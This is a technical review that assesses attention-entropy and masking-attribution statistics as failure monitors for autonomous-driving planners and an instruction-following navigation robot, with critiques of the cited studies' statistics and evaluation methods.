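Benabdelouahad and colleagues computed entropy over the five category shares rather than the 280 individual weights, so its maximum is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Entropy averaged 1.770 bits in calm phases and 1.803 in dangerous ones, and its mean within-episode correlation with risk was +0.199. They had not expected the rise, since a planner might plausibly narrow its focus under threat. They attribute the rise to attention moving from the road, the largest category, to other road users, a small one, which makes the shares more even.

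Over all time steps, entropy ranged from 0.91 to 2.19 bits, so the entropy gap between the calm and dangerous phases is under 3% of the observed range. The published results do not include the spread within each phase, but assuming one gives an idea of how an alarm would perform. If entropy followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits in both phases, which is consistent with the observed range, the AUROC would be about 0.55. A threshold that raised an alarm in 5% of calm time steps would catch about 7% of dangerous ones. Halving the standard deviation would raise the AUROC only to 0.59 and the detection rate only to 9%.

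The gap has a p-value below 0.0001, but that does not mean the gap is large. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if entropy and risk were unrelated. It shrinks as the sample grows, so with thousands of observations, even a difference of no practical use can have a tiny p-value. This p-value comes from a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test treats every time step as an independent observation, but successive steps are a tenth of a second apart, and a car at town speed moves little more than a metre in that time.

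Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, explain how such dependence makes the usual significance formula for correlations overconfident. The remedy replaces the number of observations n with an effective sample size ν:

ν = n / [1 + 2 · Σₖ (1 − k/n) · rₖ · sₖ]

Here rₖ and sₖ are the correlations of each series with itself k steps later, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If both series lose a tenth of their self-correlation at each step, 80 time steps carry about as much information as 9 independent observations. A correlation would then have to exceed roughly 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.22 for 80 independent observations. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, add that Fisher's transform no longer stabilises the variance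 in autocorrelated data.

This casts doubt on the finding that 80.6% of scenarios showed a significant correlation between risk and attention to other road users. The interval around the average of +0.291 is more reliable. It is about four times as wide as the number of time steps alone would imply, so it evidently reflects the differences between scenarios, which are separate drives. The published results include no such interval for entropy and no count of the scenarios in which entropy rose.

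### Why grouping can reverse the direction

A monitor that computed entropy over all 280 tokens might find that it falls in danger, even if the five category shares become more even. To see why, write the weight on token j in category c as

aⱼ = P_c · qⱼ

where P_c is the category's total share and qⱼ is the token's share within its category. Since log aⱼ = log P_c + log qⱼ, the entropy over tokens splits into two sums:

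H(tokens) = H(categories) + Σ_c P_c · H_c

H_c is the entropy within category c. Measuring only the category shares discards the whole second sum.

In the study, the complete planner directs an average of 52.1% of its attention to the road, 16.4% to the route and 5.6% to other road users. The reported attention per token implies about 5.0% for the vehicle's own states, which leaves 20.9% for traffic lights. Suppose that when a car ahead brakes, three percentage points of attention move from the road to other road users, and all the attention on road users narrows from 40 tokens to the 5 that represent the braking car. Suppose also that the planner spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it uses within each category.

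| | Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 200 | 52.1% | 49.1% |
| Traffic lights | 25 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Route | 10 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Other road users | 40, then 5 | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Own vehicle | 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Category entropy (bits) | | 1.839 | 1.924 |
| Weighted entropy within categories (bits) | | 5.912 | 5.584 |
| Token entropy (bits) | | 7.751 | 7.508 |

Category entropy rises by about 0.085 bits, but token entropy falls by about 0.24 bits. Most of the fall comes from the road. Its share of attention is multiplied by its internal entropy of log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, so losing three percentage points removes 0.23 bits. The contribution from road users falls by another 0.10 bits because attention among them narrows, even though their total share grows. Without the narrowing, token entropy would rise by 0.016 bits, so whether it rises or falls here depends on whether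 the planner singles out one vehicle.

In this scene, an engineer would look for high entropy if it were measured over categories, but low entropy if it were measured over tokens. Benabdelouahad and colleagues published only category entropy, so it is unknown whether token entropy in their planners rises or falls with collision risk. Differences in grouping may also partly explain why studies of other networks report opposite directions.

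### How the reward changes attention

Changing the reward shifted attention much more than danger did. Route tokens received 7.1% of the basic planner's attention, 33.5% of the minimal planner's and 16.4% of the complete planner's. The road received 63.2%, 42.7% and 52.1%, respectively. The basic planner's low route share makes sense because its reward doesn't depend on following the route, but its averages come from only three scenarios, compared with 50 for each of the others. The minimal and complete planners have the same route and progress terms, so something else must explain why the complete planner gave the route half as much attention. Because attention always sums to 1, the complete planner's added reward terms presumably drew some of it away from the route.

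Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that the penalty for a short time to collision taught the complete planner a "vigilance prior", a habit of watching other road users even when the scene is calm. On average, the complete planner gave other road users 5.6% of its attention, against 4.2% for the minimal planner. But the evidence from individual scenarios is weak. In calm phases, the complete planner paid them more attention in 16 of 26 scenarios, and a fair coin would produce at least 16 heads in 26 tosses about one time in six. The reported average increase of 151% leaves out the other ten scenarios, where the gap was absent or reversed. The complete planner's reward also added comfort and speed terms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the collision penalty.

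The reward may affect whether attention rises or falls with risk. In one scenario, the correlation between risk and attention to other road users was +0.61 for the complete planner and −0.39 for the minimal one. In another, the values were +0.30 and −0.46. The team found five such reversals among the 16 scenarios where the complete planner's correlation was strong. If an engineer designed an alarm for the complete planner that sounds when attention rises, then used it on the minimal planner in those five scenarios, it would become less likely to sound as risk increased.

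Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that without the collision penalty the minimal planner attends to the road to find an escape path, which is plausible but untested. They acknowledge that the planners drive differently and so meet partly different risks in the same scenario. A reversal therefore does not show opposite responses to identical inputs. They also examined only one trained network per reward. All three started from the same random seed, which gave them the same initial weights, but the results cannot show how much attention would vary between networks trained on the same reward with different seeds. Some of the reversals might also appear between two such networks.

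Either cause could make an alarm threshold set for one planner fail on another. While braking, the basic planner put 72% of its attention on the road, so the entropy across the five categories could not exceed 1.42 bits, however evenly it divided the rest. An alarm set to sound above 1.803 bits, the complete planner's average entropy in danger, would therefore never sound while the basic planner braked this way. The threshold would need to be validated again after a change of reward, and perhaps after any new training run.

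### Dangerous scenes and planner errors

Benabdelouahad and colleagues propose attention analysis as a "practical diagnostic" for reward design. An engineer who adds a penalty for driving too close could check whether the planner now attends more to other vehicles. This check requires only averages over many scenarios, which an engineer can examine before release. The team did not set a threshold, measure detection or false-alarm rates, or test whether attention changed before a failure.

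Their risk score could not have settled that question, because it describes the scene and not the quality of the plan. Suppose a van cuts in two metres ahead. R rises sharply, attention moves to the van, and the planner brakes in time. Attention and risk rise together here because the planner responded correctly, and an alarm at that moment could replace a good plan with a worse fallback. Conversely, if a planner misjudges a bend on an empty road and drives into a ditch, R stays at zero because no other road user is nearby.

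Results from Charraut and colleagues show that dangerous scenes often end safely. Their best planner trained with reinforcement learning let the time to collision with a vehicle ahead drop to 0.95 seconds or less in about 7.5% of scenarios, but it collided in only 1.7%. Even if every collision had followed such a close approach, a monitor that detected close approaches perfectly would have a precision of about 23% as a predictor of collisions. Charraut and colleagues put the rate of at-fault collisions lower, at 1.2%. The other vehicles replay their recorded motion, so one of them can run into the back of a planner that drives more slowly than the original human driver did.

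In this setting, a monitor also does not need attention to detect a dangerous scene. The planner already receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and a few lines of code can compute the time to collision from them. To be useful, attention entropy would have to add information that this calculation lacks, such as a sign that the planner has failed to account for a vehicle the calculation flags. A correlation between entropy and R cannot show this, because a signal that merely duplicated R would correlate perfectly with it.

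In one scenario, the basic planner's attention to other road users tracked risk almost perfectly, with a correlation of +0.99, yet its run ended after 39 of 80 steps. The complete and minimal planners had correlations of about +0.77 and completed theirs. The early ending may partly explain the +0.99, since two quantities that both rise steadily until a crash will have nearly the same ranks whether or not they are otherwise related. Even so, a monitor that treated a high correlation as a sign of health would have rated the failing planner highest.

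The complete planner's own failures would have made a more useful test. Eight of its 50 runs ended early in a collision or off the road, while none of the minimal planner's runs on the same scenarios ended early. At a success rate of 97.4%, only one or two failures would be expected, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also do not compare attention or entropy before the eight failures with attention or entropy in successful runs. Eight failures are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but the comparison could have shown whether entropy changed before the planner failed.

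Such a test would still cover only familiar conditions, because the 50 scenarios come from the same dataset as the training drives. When Charraut and colleagues moved planners trained on Waymo data to nuPlan, a separate collection of recorded drives, their success rate fell from 97.3% to 87.7%. A monitor would have the most failures to catch on unfamiliar roads, where attention might behave quite differently.

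Judging a planner's errors requires a label that depends on its plan. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) uses two such labels to score plans against recorded drives. The first is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. The second is whether the vehicle would overlap an obstacle at any point along its planned path. Distance from the human path is an imperfect measure of error, since passing a parked van a little wider than the human did may be just as safe. But both labels, unlike R, can give a good score to a planner that handles a dangerous scene well.

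## Attribution entropy in three camera-based planners

A monitor that judges the plan as well as the scene needs a measure of what the plan depended on. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights provide one. Masking is a more direct method, which involves covering part of the camera image, running the planner again and measuring how far its path moves. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues did this for three planners and computed the entropy of the resulting maps, along with two related statistics. Together, the three statistics predicted collisions moderately well on recorded drives, but each plan took minutes to analyse.

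### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights do not reliably show which inputs are responsible for a prediction. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, which read a text word by word. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, the gradient and the change in the output when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with the effect of deletion. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network mixes the words before attention acts, so a weight no longer refers to a single word. DrivoR's registers, which blend many parts of an image, could cause the same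 problem.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative review, the original weights favoured the word "waste", but they found very different weights, favouring "was", that left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling does not change entropy, but some of the substitute weights put all the attention on one arbitrary word, which makes the entropy zero. A model can therefore make the same prediction with very different attention entropies.

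Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights cannot vary freely, because training fits the attention layer and the other layers to one another. They added that a second set of weights giving the same answer does not make the first meaningless. They also showed that some of the tasks were poor tests. On news articles, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score (like F3, but counting precision and recall equally) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed little there.

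Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This often worked, and they conceded that attention does not provide a single true account of a prediction. But the substitute weights were less informative. On film reviews, a simpler network that saw one word at a time reached an F1 of 0.905 when guided by the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted that attention correlated weakly with gradients and deletion, so the two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as an explanation.

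If attention entropy reliably changed before failures, it could trigger an alarm whether or not the attention weights had caused the plan. But without a causal link, there is less reason to expect the relationship to hold in new conditions. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) gives an example from fake-speech detection. The correlation between attention and measured influence was +0.62 in one test condition and −0.28 in another, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The attention map was equally stable in both conditions, so its stability did not reveal the difference.

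### Removing objects from a driving scene

The 2019 dispute concerned recurrent text models. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested a driving transformer, PlanT 2.0, which receives each nearby road user as a separate token. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and measured the change in the plan. An object's relevance is

R = max(Δv / 2.0, ADE / 1.5)

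where Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second and ADE is the average distance in metres between the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if R exceeds 1. The two divisors allow for noise, since merely listing the same objects in a different order can change PlanT's speed or path. Each divisor is the 99th percentile of those changes.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then ranked the objects by attention and classified every object above the first sharp drop as relevant. With attention summed over all heads and layers, and the cut-off set to find as many relevant objects as possible, the method found 98.3% of the relevant objects on straight single-lane roads. At intersections it found about 85% when there was one relevant object, but only about 48% when there were two, typically missing one of them. With the cut-off set for precision instead, about a quarter of the objects it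 selected on straight roads were relevant, and about half at intersections. Using attention from the last layer alone gave the worst results.

The success on simple roads came mostly from PlanT's tendency to attend to the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT learned this from the rule-based driver it was trained to imitate, which sets its speed according to the vehicle ahead. In one intersection scene, PlanT kept attending to a vehicle that was leaving the junction and did not attend to another that was crossing its planned path.

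Their standard of relevance is imperfect. An object that lowers the planned speed by 1.9 metres per second counts as irrelevant, so some of the apparent false positives did influence the plan. Removing one object at a time can also hide influence. In a queue of stopped cars, for example, deleting the nearest may barely change the plan because the next car still blocks the lane. Even so, PlanT's attention was spread over relevant and irrelevant objects alike, which makes it hard to read as a list of what the plan depends on. Its entropy may therefore partly reflect how many irrelevant objects are nearby.

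*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concluded from the earlier dispute that anyone who wants to know which inputs matter should use a method designed to measure that. Yang and colleagues also reject attention as unfaithful. They cite ThirdEye as an attention-based monitor, although ThirdEye's maps came from gradients. They did not compare their signal with the attention entropy of the same planners.

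### Attribution by masking

The planners in the study take images from six cameras around the vehicle. Yang and colleagues divided each image into superpixels, small regions of similar colour, and pooled the regions from all six cameras. To test a set of regions S, they replaced pixels with a fixed baseline value, ran the planner again, and described the result with two scores.

Sufficiency: F_suf(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

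Necessity: F_nec(S) = ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

Here V is the set of all regions, ŷ is the original path, ŷ(S) is the path when only S remains visible, and ŷ(V∖S) is the path when S alone is covered. The bars denote the distance between two paths. Sufficiency is near zero, its maximum, if S alone reproduces the plan. Necessity is high if the plan changes without S. The search maximises a weighted sum of the two:

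F(S) = λ_suf · F_suf(S) + λ_nec · F_nec(S)

An example shows why both sufficiency and necessity are needed. Suppose that covering everything moves the path by 4 metres, but leaving either of two lane lines visible keeps it in place. The search adds the left line first and then the right. Sufficiency rises by 4 with the left line and does not change with the right. Necessity rises by 4 only when the right line is added, because covering the left line alone has no effect while covering both moves the path by 4 metres. With equal weights, each line gains 4. If the planner instead depended on the left line alone, that line would gain 8 and the right line nothing. The combined score thus distinguishes a plan with a backup from one that depends on a single piece of evidence, and the entropy of the map is lower in the second case.

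Finding the best order exactly is impractical, so the search is greedy and adds the region that raises F the most at each step. Ranking 100 regions this way takes 5,050 tests (100 for the first choice, 99 for the second, and so on), and each test needs the planner to run on altered images. To reduce the number of tests, Yang and colleagues search in two stages. The coarse stage merges neighbouring regions into groups and ranks the groups. The refinement stage ranks the regions inside each group, treating all higher-ranked groups as already selected. With ten groups of ten, this takes 55 tests for the groups and 550 for the regions inside them, or 605 in total. In practice, the method took between a fifth and just over a quarter of the time of EAGLE, which runs the full greedy search.

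Each region's attribution score is how much it raised F when the search added it. The final map uses absolute values, so a region that moved the path away from the original counts as much as one that supported the original path.

### Entropy, spatial variance and the Gini coefficient

Yang and colleagues scale the map so that its values sum to 1 over every pixel of all six cameras. The attribution entropy H is the Shannon entropy of these values. Low entropy means that the plan depends on a small part of the view. They hypothesize that such a plan is fragile, because a shadow or a passing lorry could remove most of its evidence. They therefore treat low entropy as the warning sign, whereas in the Waymo study entropy rose with danger. As with token categories, the entropy splits into a part between cameras and a part within them. The part between cameras can't exceed log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits,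 while the part within them can reach about 20 bits, so H is a poor measure of how the planner divides its reliance among cameras.

Unlike entropy, the spatial variance distinguishes one bright patch from the same pixels scattered over the image:

σ² = Σ_c (m_c / m) · Σ_i (M_i / m_c) · ‖r_i − r̄_c‖²

The inner sum runs over the pixels of camera c. M_i is the attribution at pixel i, r_i is its position, m_c is the camera's total attribution, m is the total for all cameras, and r̄_c is the camera's centre of attribution. A low variance means the reliance within each image is concentrated around one place. Yang and colleagues also treat this as a sign of over-reliance.

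The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, covers the division among cameras:

G = Σ_c Σ_d |m_c − m_d| / (2 · 6 · m)

Both sums run over the six cameras. G is 0 if all six contribute equally, 0.67 if two contribute equally and the rest nothing, and 0.83 if only one contributes. A high G is the warning sign. No two of the three statistics had a correlation above 0.12 in absolute value, so each could add information to a prediction.

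### Results on nuScenes

Yang and colleagues tested BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, with their developers' released weights, on all 150 validation scenes in nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They combined the statistics using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The table gives the AUROC for collisions, meaning planned paths that overlap a recorded obstacle.

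| Signal | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution entropy alone | 0.721 | 0.691 | 0.606 |
| Spatial variance alone | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Gini coefficient alone | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| All three | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| All three, held-out scenes | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| All three, maps from RISE | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Object-count controls | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
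| Ten further scene controls | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |

Entropy was the best single statistic for BridgeAD and UniAD, but spatial variance was clearly better for GenAD. Entropy also did not predict how far GenAD's paths were from the human driver's (rank correlation 0.035 ± 0.041). An engineer could not assume that entropy would work on a new planner and would have to refit the combination of statistics for each one.

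The combined result held up on new scenes. Yang and colleagues fitted the regression on 80% of the scenes, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 20 random splits. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, they kept each scene whole when splitting the data and computed their error margins by resampling scenes. The margins on held-out scenes are fairly wide, at 0.06 to 0.09.

The object-count controls test whether the maps merely reflect a crowded scene. They are the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their division among the cameras. Attribution did much better than these. The ten further controls, which include the vehicle's speed and the number of approaching vehicles, were stronger. They nearly matched entropy alone on BridgeAD and UniAD, but the three attribution statistics together still did better, and combining those statistics with the ten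 controls raised the AUROC to about 0.80.

The controls may also be stronger than the table suggests. On GenAD the ten controls together scored 0.477, below chance, although the vehicle's speed alone scored 0.648. A regression normally does at least about as well as its best input, so missing values or a fitting problem may have weakened this baseline. Yang and colleagues also left out time to collision and anything computed from the planned path, because these come too close to the definition of a collision. That is reasonable for a study of what attribution measures, but it means the study doesn't show whether attribution adds anything to such direct checks.

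In a test closer to how an alarm would work, the team flagged the held-out plans with the highest predicted error and counted how many were among the 10% farthest from the human driver's path. Flagging 10% of plans caught 40% to 42% of these worst plans, about four times as many as random choice. In a set of 1,000 plans, a monitor would flag 100 and catch about 40 of the worst 100, with about 60 false alarms and 60 misses. Flagging 20% caught 61% to 64% of the worst plans, but the share of flags that were correct fell to about 31%.

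RISE is an older attribution method that repeatedly covers random parts of the images and checks which visible regions tend to preserve the output. The signal was weaker with RISE's maps but did not disappear. These maps were also less faithful by standard tests, such as how quickly the original plan returns as regions reappear in order of importance. This suggests that more faithful maps give better warnings, but the pattern is uneven. The AUROC fell by only 0.04 on GenAD, where RISE was much less faithful, compared with 0.13 on BridgeAD.

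### Why recorded collisions are weak evidence

All of these tests are open-loop, so none of the "collisions" happened. The recorded road users cannot react, so if the planner sets off earlier than the human did, its path may overlap a car that would have slowed down in reality. A vehicle also replans many times a second, so it may correct a path that ends in an obstacle before it gets there. Open-loop tests can also miss failures, because a small steering error may count as harmless in every recorded frame, yet repeated errors can carry the vehicle off the road. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery among what open-loop tests cannot measure.

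In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Among seven planners, UniAD had the lowest open-loop path error but the second-lowest closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only seven planners. Among eight planners, NAVSIM's open-loop collision score (the NC term in DrivoR's formula) had a correlation of 0.45 with closed-loop driving. All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so the score barely distinguished them.

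These figures rank different planners, whereas a monitor ranks the plans of one planner, so the collision labels in the attribution study could still be right. Open-loop results can also sometimes be informative. In the more varied scenes of *DriveE2E* (2025), the planner with the largest path error also drove worst in closed loop, although the planner with the smallest error did not drive best.

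nuScenes has a further weakness that bears directly on attribution. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, matched camera-based planners with a simple network called AD-MLP and reduced the average path error by about 20%. As *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) points out, AD-MLP works from the vehicle's own state and past path. If a camera-based planner also mostly extends its current motion, its attribution map will consist of small and possibly meaningless differences.

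For UniAD, the vehicle's speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with path error, higher than the 0.299 for the three attribution statistics. Combining the statistics with the ten scene controls raised the correlation to 0.478, so attribution still added information that speed lacked.

A closed-loop test would give researchers many failures to study. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD completed only 16% of the routes in the Bench2Drive simulator without an infraction, and BridgeAD 23%. Researchers could save the camera images from these drives and compute the maps afterwards, so the test would be possible even though the method is slow.

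### What a faster version would have to preserve

The method is too slow to use in a moving vehicle. One map took 174 seconds for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 2.4 kilometres in 174 seconds. To finish within a tenth of a second, the method would need to run about 1,700 to 12,700 times faster. Yang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool for use before release and suggest that gradients might make real-time monitoring possible.

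A gradient covers every pixel at once, without the separate run for each region that masking requires. But it cannot simply replace masking in the formulas above. The distance between the new and original paths is at its minimum, zero, when the image is unaltered, so its gradient there is either zero or undefined. The calculation would have to use the path's coordinates instead, or start from a different image.

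Integrated Gradients, which takes the second approach, averages the gradients over a series of images that fade from a blank frame to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's total change in value. *TuringPAI* (2026) applied it to a planned path across seven camera views, but only to inspect the maps by eye. The method needs a forward and a backward pass for each image in the series, so the amount of computation depends on how many images are needed for a stable map.

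Any replacement for masking should still detect the effect of losing a whole object. If either of two lane lines is enough to guide the vehicle, a small change to one may have no effect, so an ordinary gradient could assign almost no attribution to either. Masking assigns attribution to them because it measures the effect of removing both. The new method would also need to score all six cameras on a common scale, since entropy and the Gini coefficient both compare attribution between views.

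Entropy is particularly sensitive to noise. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) criticises existing attention and gradient methods for highlighting pixels unrelated to the model's decision. Suppose the true map spreads its attribution evenly over 1% of the pixels. If noise moves a fifth of the total to the remaining pixels, the entropy rises by about 2 bits, even though most of the attribution is still on the right pixels. A plan that relied on very little evidence could then look safe. Averaging the gradients within superpixels should reduce the effect.

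Another option is to train a small network to predict the map. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) similarly attached an attribution module to a finished planner and trained it on targets computed from the planner's gradients. Engineers could instead use precomputed masking maps as the targets. The network would then add little computation while driving, but its maps might be least accurate in unfamiliar scenes, where the planner is also more likely to fail.

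The monitor depends on ranking plans by risk, so a method whose maps closely resemble the masking maps could still be inadequate. Switching to RISE reduced the monitor's accuracy. If a faster version lost as much, it would do worse on BridgeAD and UniAD than the ten scene controls, most of which a vehicle could compute from its own speed and the objects it detects.

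## Attention-head entropy as a live alarm on a mobile robot

The closest published work to a working attention-entropy alarm concerns a wheeled robot, not a car. The robot navigates buildings by following instructions in everyday language. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) monitored three of the 1,024 attention heads in the robot's navigation model. In simulated buildings, their alarm sounded in 42% to 45% of the runs that left their route and in 10% to 12% of those that stayed on it.

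The navigation model, NaVILA, is a vision-language-action model, meaning a language model that also takes images and outputs actions. At each call, it receives the instruction, the current camera frame and seven earlier frames, and outputs a written command such as "turn left 30 degrees". It has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads.

### Choosing three heads out of 1,024

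To collect examples of failure, Jeong and colleagues ran NaVILA in a simulator on routes marked by waypoints. A run counted as deviating once the robot had moved away from its next waypoint several times in a row, and the label applied from the first of those moves. Of 1,000 training runs, 617 stayed on the route, 304 began well and then strayed, and 79 were off the route from the start. The median distance from the route was 0.13 metres in normal steps and 2.38 metres in deviating ones, so the labels separate the two clearly. But the labels do not measure danger, since leaving the route may be harmless. If the robot found its way back, the team cut the run at that point, so the results do not show how the alarm behaves after a recovery.

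The team then scored every head on how well it followed the instruction. They arranged its attention weights in a grid with one row per camera frame and one column per word (strictly, per text token). In a head that tracks the robot's progress, early frames should go with early words and late frames with late words, so that the largest weights lie along the diagonal. The score is

alignment = U × P × [λD + (1 − λ)S]

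U is high if all frames have similar total attention, and P is high if each frame's attention is concentrated on one stretch of the instruction. D is high if that stretch lies near the diagonal, and S is high if it moves forward smoothly from frame to frame. The constant λ balances D and S. Because U multiplies the other terms, a head that gives most frames little or no attention gets a low score even if its attention follows the diagonal closely. Jeong and colleagues averaged the scores over runs in which the robot reached its goal by an optimal route.

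They ranked the best-aligned heads by how much P differed between normal and deviating steps, using Cohen's d (the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation). The three selected heads are in layers 14, 16 and 21. Because the ranking uses the absolute difference, a head whose attention sharpens during failures could rank as high as one whose attention spreads, but the alarm flags only high entropy.

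A head with a tidy attention pattern does not necessarily help to steer. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) tested heads in video-generating networks by setting their outputs to zero, and found that some heads whose attention clearly traced an object's path were not responsible for planning its motion. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) selected heads in two robot models by score, then checked them by disabling them. Jeong and colleagues report no such check. Their alarm can work without one, but the three heads might stop tracking the route after retraining even if the robot still drives well.

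### A threshold below 1

While the robot moves, the monitor computes the normalised entropy of the three heads' attention and averages it over heads and frames. It then divides this average, Eₜ, by its mean over the previous ten steps:

Rₜ = Eₜ / [(Eₜ₋₁ + … + Eₜ₋₁₀) / 10]

The alarm sounds when R stays above 0.95 for nine consecutive steps. The usual level of entropy differs between scenes, which was a problem with the Waymo planners. Dividing by the recent average lets one threshold work across scenes.

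With a threshold of 0.95, the alarm can sound even when entropy does not rise, although Jeong and colleagues describe a high ratio as a sudden scattering of attention. If entropy stays constant, the ratio R is 1.00 and the alarm sounds after nine steps. A single step at or below 0.95 resets the count, so the robot avoids an alarm only if entropy dips at least 5% below its recent average at least once in every nine steps. A steady fall of about 1% per step would keep the alarm silent.

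The alarm therefore responds when attention fails to sharpen again. This may suit a robot following instructions, because its attention might sharpen briefly each time it finishes one part of the instruction and starts the next, whereas a lost robot sees nothing that matches the words. Jeong and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The rule may also partly respond to run length, because a longer run has more chances to go nine steps without a dip. In runs that strayed, the normal phase lasted a median of six to seven steps and the deviating phase nine to ten. If the monitor needs ten earlier values before it starts counting, it can't sound an alarm before step 19, by which time many of these runs have ended. It may instead start with a partly filled window. Either way, the published comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a timer that stops the robot after a fixed number of steps.

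The team tried 9,000 combinations of the number of heads, window length, patience (the number of consecutive steps required) and threshold. They kept the one that detected the most deviating training runs with false alarms in fewer than 10% of normal runs. The detection and false-alarm rates both fell rapidly as the threshold passed 1.0, so an alarm that required an actual rise in entropy would have missed many more deviating runs.

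### Results by run and by step

Jeong and colleagues compared the alarm with two simple rules. The stagnation rule flags a robot whose position barely changes, and the failed-move rule flags one that does not advance after a forward command. The table gives the share of deviating runs detected and the share of normal runs flagged. Familiar buildings are those that also appear in the training runs.

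| Alarm | Familiar: detected | Familiar: false alarms | Unfamiliar: detected | Unfamiliar: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head entropy | 44.6% | 11.7% | 41.9% | 9.6% |
| Stagnation | 24.5% | 4.8% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| Failed move | 0.3% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

Head entropy detects more deviations than stagnation but also causes about twice as many false alarms. If the stagnation rule also flagged some of the remaining runs at random until its false-alarm rate matched, it would detect about 30% of deviating runs in familiar buildings and 32% in unfamiliar ones, still fewer than head entropy. Head entropy also performed almost the same as on the training runs, where it detected 43.9% of deviating runs with 9.6% false alarms. The rule selected from 9,000 settings therefore also works on runs that weren't used to choose it.

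In the unfamiliar buildings, 810 of 1,839 runs strayed. The alarm would have caught about 339 of them and flagged about 99 of the 1,029 normal runs, so roughly three quarters of its alarms were correct. That share depends on how often NaVILA strays. If only 2.6% of runs failed, as with the best Waymo planner, only about one alarm in ten would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

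The figures for individual steps look much better, with a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 65.1% in unfamiliar buildings. But they cover only runs that began well and then strayed, so they exclude every run that stayed normal. Long deviations also count for more because they contribute more steps. In the training set for these runs, 4,271 of 6,548 steps were deviating. A monitor that flagged every step would have a precision of 65%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 79%, higher than the 74.1% that head entropy achieved. The figures for whole runs are a better guide to how often the robot would stop correctly or needlessly.

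On RxR, a second set of routes with more complex instructions, the alarm detected 36.1% of deviating runs in familiar buildings and 32.7% in unfamiliar ones, with false alarms in 6.7% and 9.7% of normal runs. Jeong and colleagues call the signal "dataset-agnostic", but they reselected the heads using RxR's training runs. The result therefore supports the selection procedure but gives little evidence on whether the original three heads would work on new kinds of instruction.

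### Nine steps of delay

On the physical robot, NaVILA runs at about 0.3 calls a second. If one step is one call, nine steps take about 30 seconds. The robot's top speed is half a metre a second, so it can travel at most about 15 metres in that time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would cover more than 400 metres.

A faster planner would shorten the delay. At DrivoR's 110 milliseconds per pass, nine steps take about one second, in which the same car travels 14 metres. But successive camera images would be almost identical, and entropy might hardly change between them. With R close to 1, a threshold of 0.95 could raise an alarm about once a second on a quiet road. An engineer would have to set the window and patience in seconds and choose a new threshold, so the robot's detection rates would no longer apply.

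*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied a robot model that plans 50 actions at a time and found that attention entropy rises along the sequence before levelling off. A car planner also outputs many future positions at once, so a monitor would need to compare the same point in each plan. Otherwise, a longer planning horizon could look like a loss of focus.

When the alarm sounds, the robot returns to its last safe position, though other responses are possible. A separate network with 4.9 million parameters steers it there, using a map of obstacles from a laser scanner. In a simulated obstacle course, this controller reached 87.3% of its goals and collided in 10.6% of attempts. Jeong and colleagues show the full sequence from alarm to return only in examples, so its success rate is unknown. If the monitor saves a new safe position at every step until the alarm, the latest one may already be off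 the route. The team also warns that the robot can repeat the mistake if it moves back but the model's internal context is not corrected.

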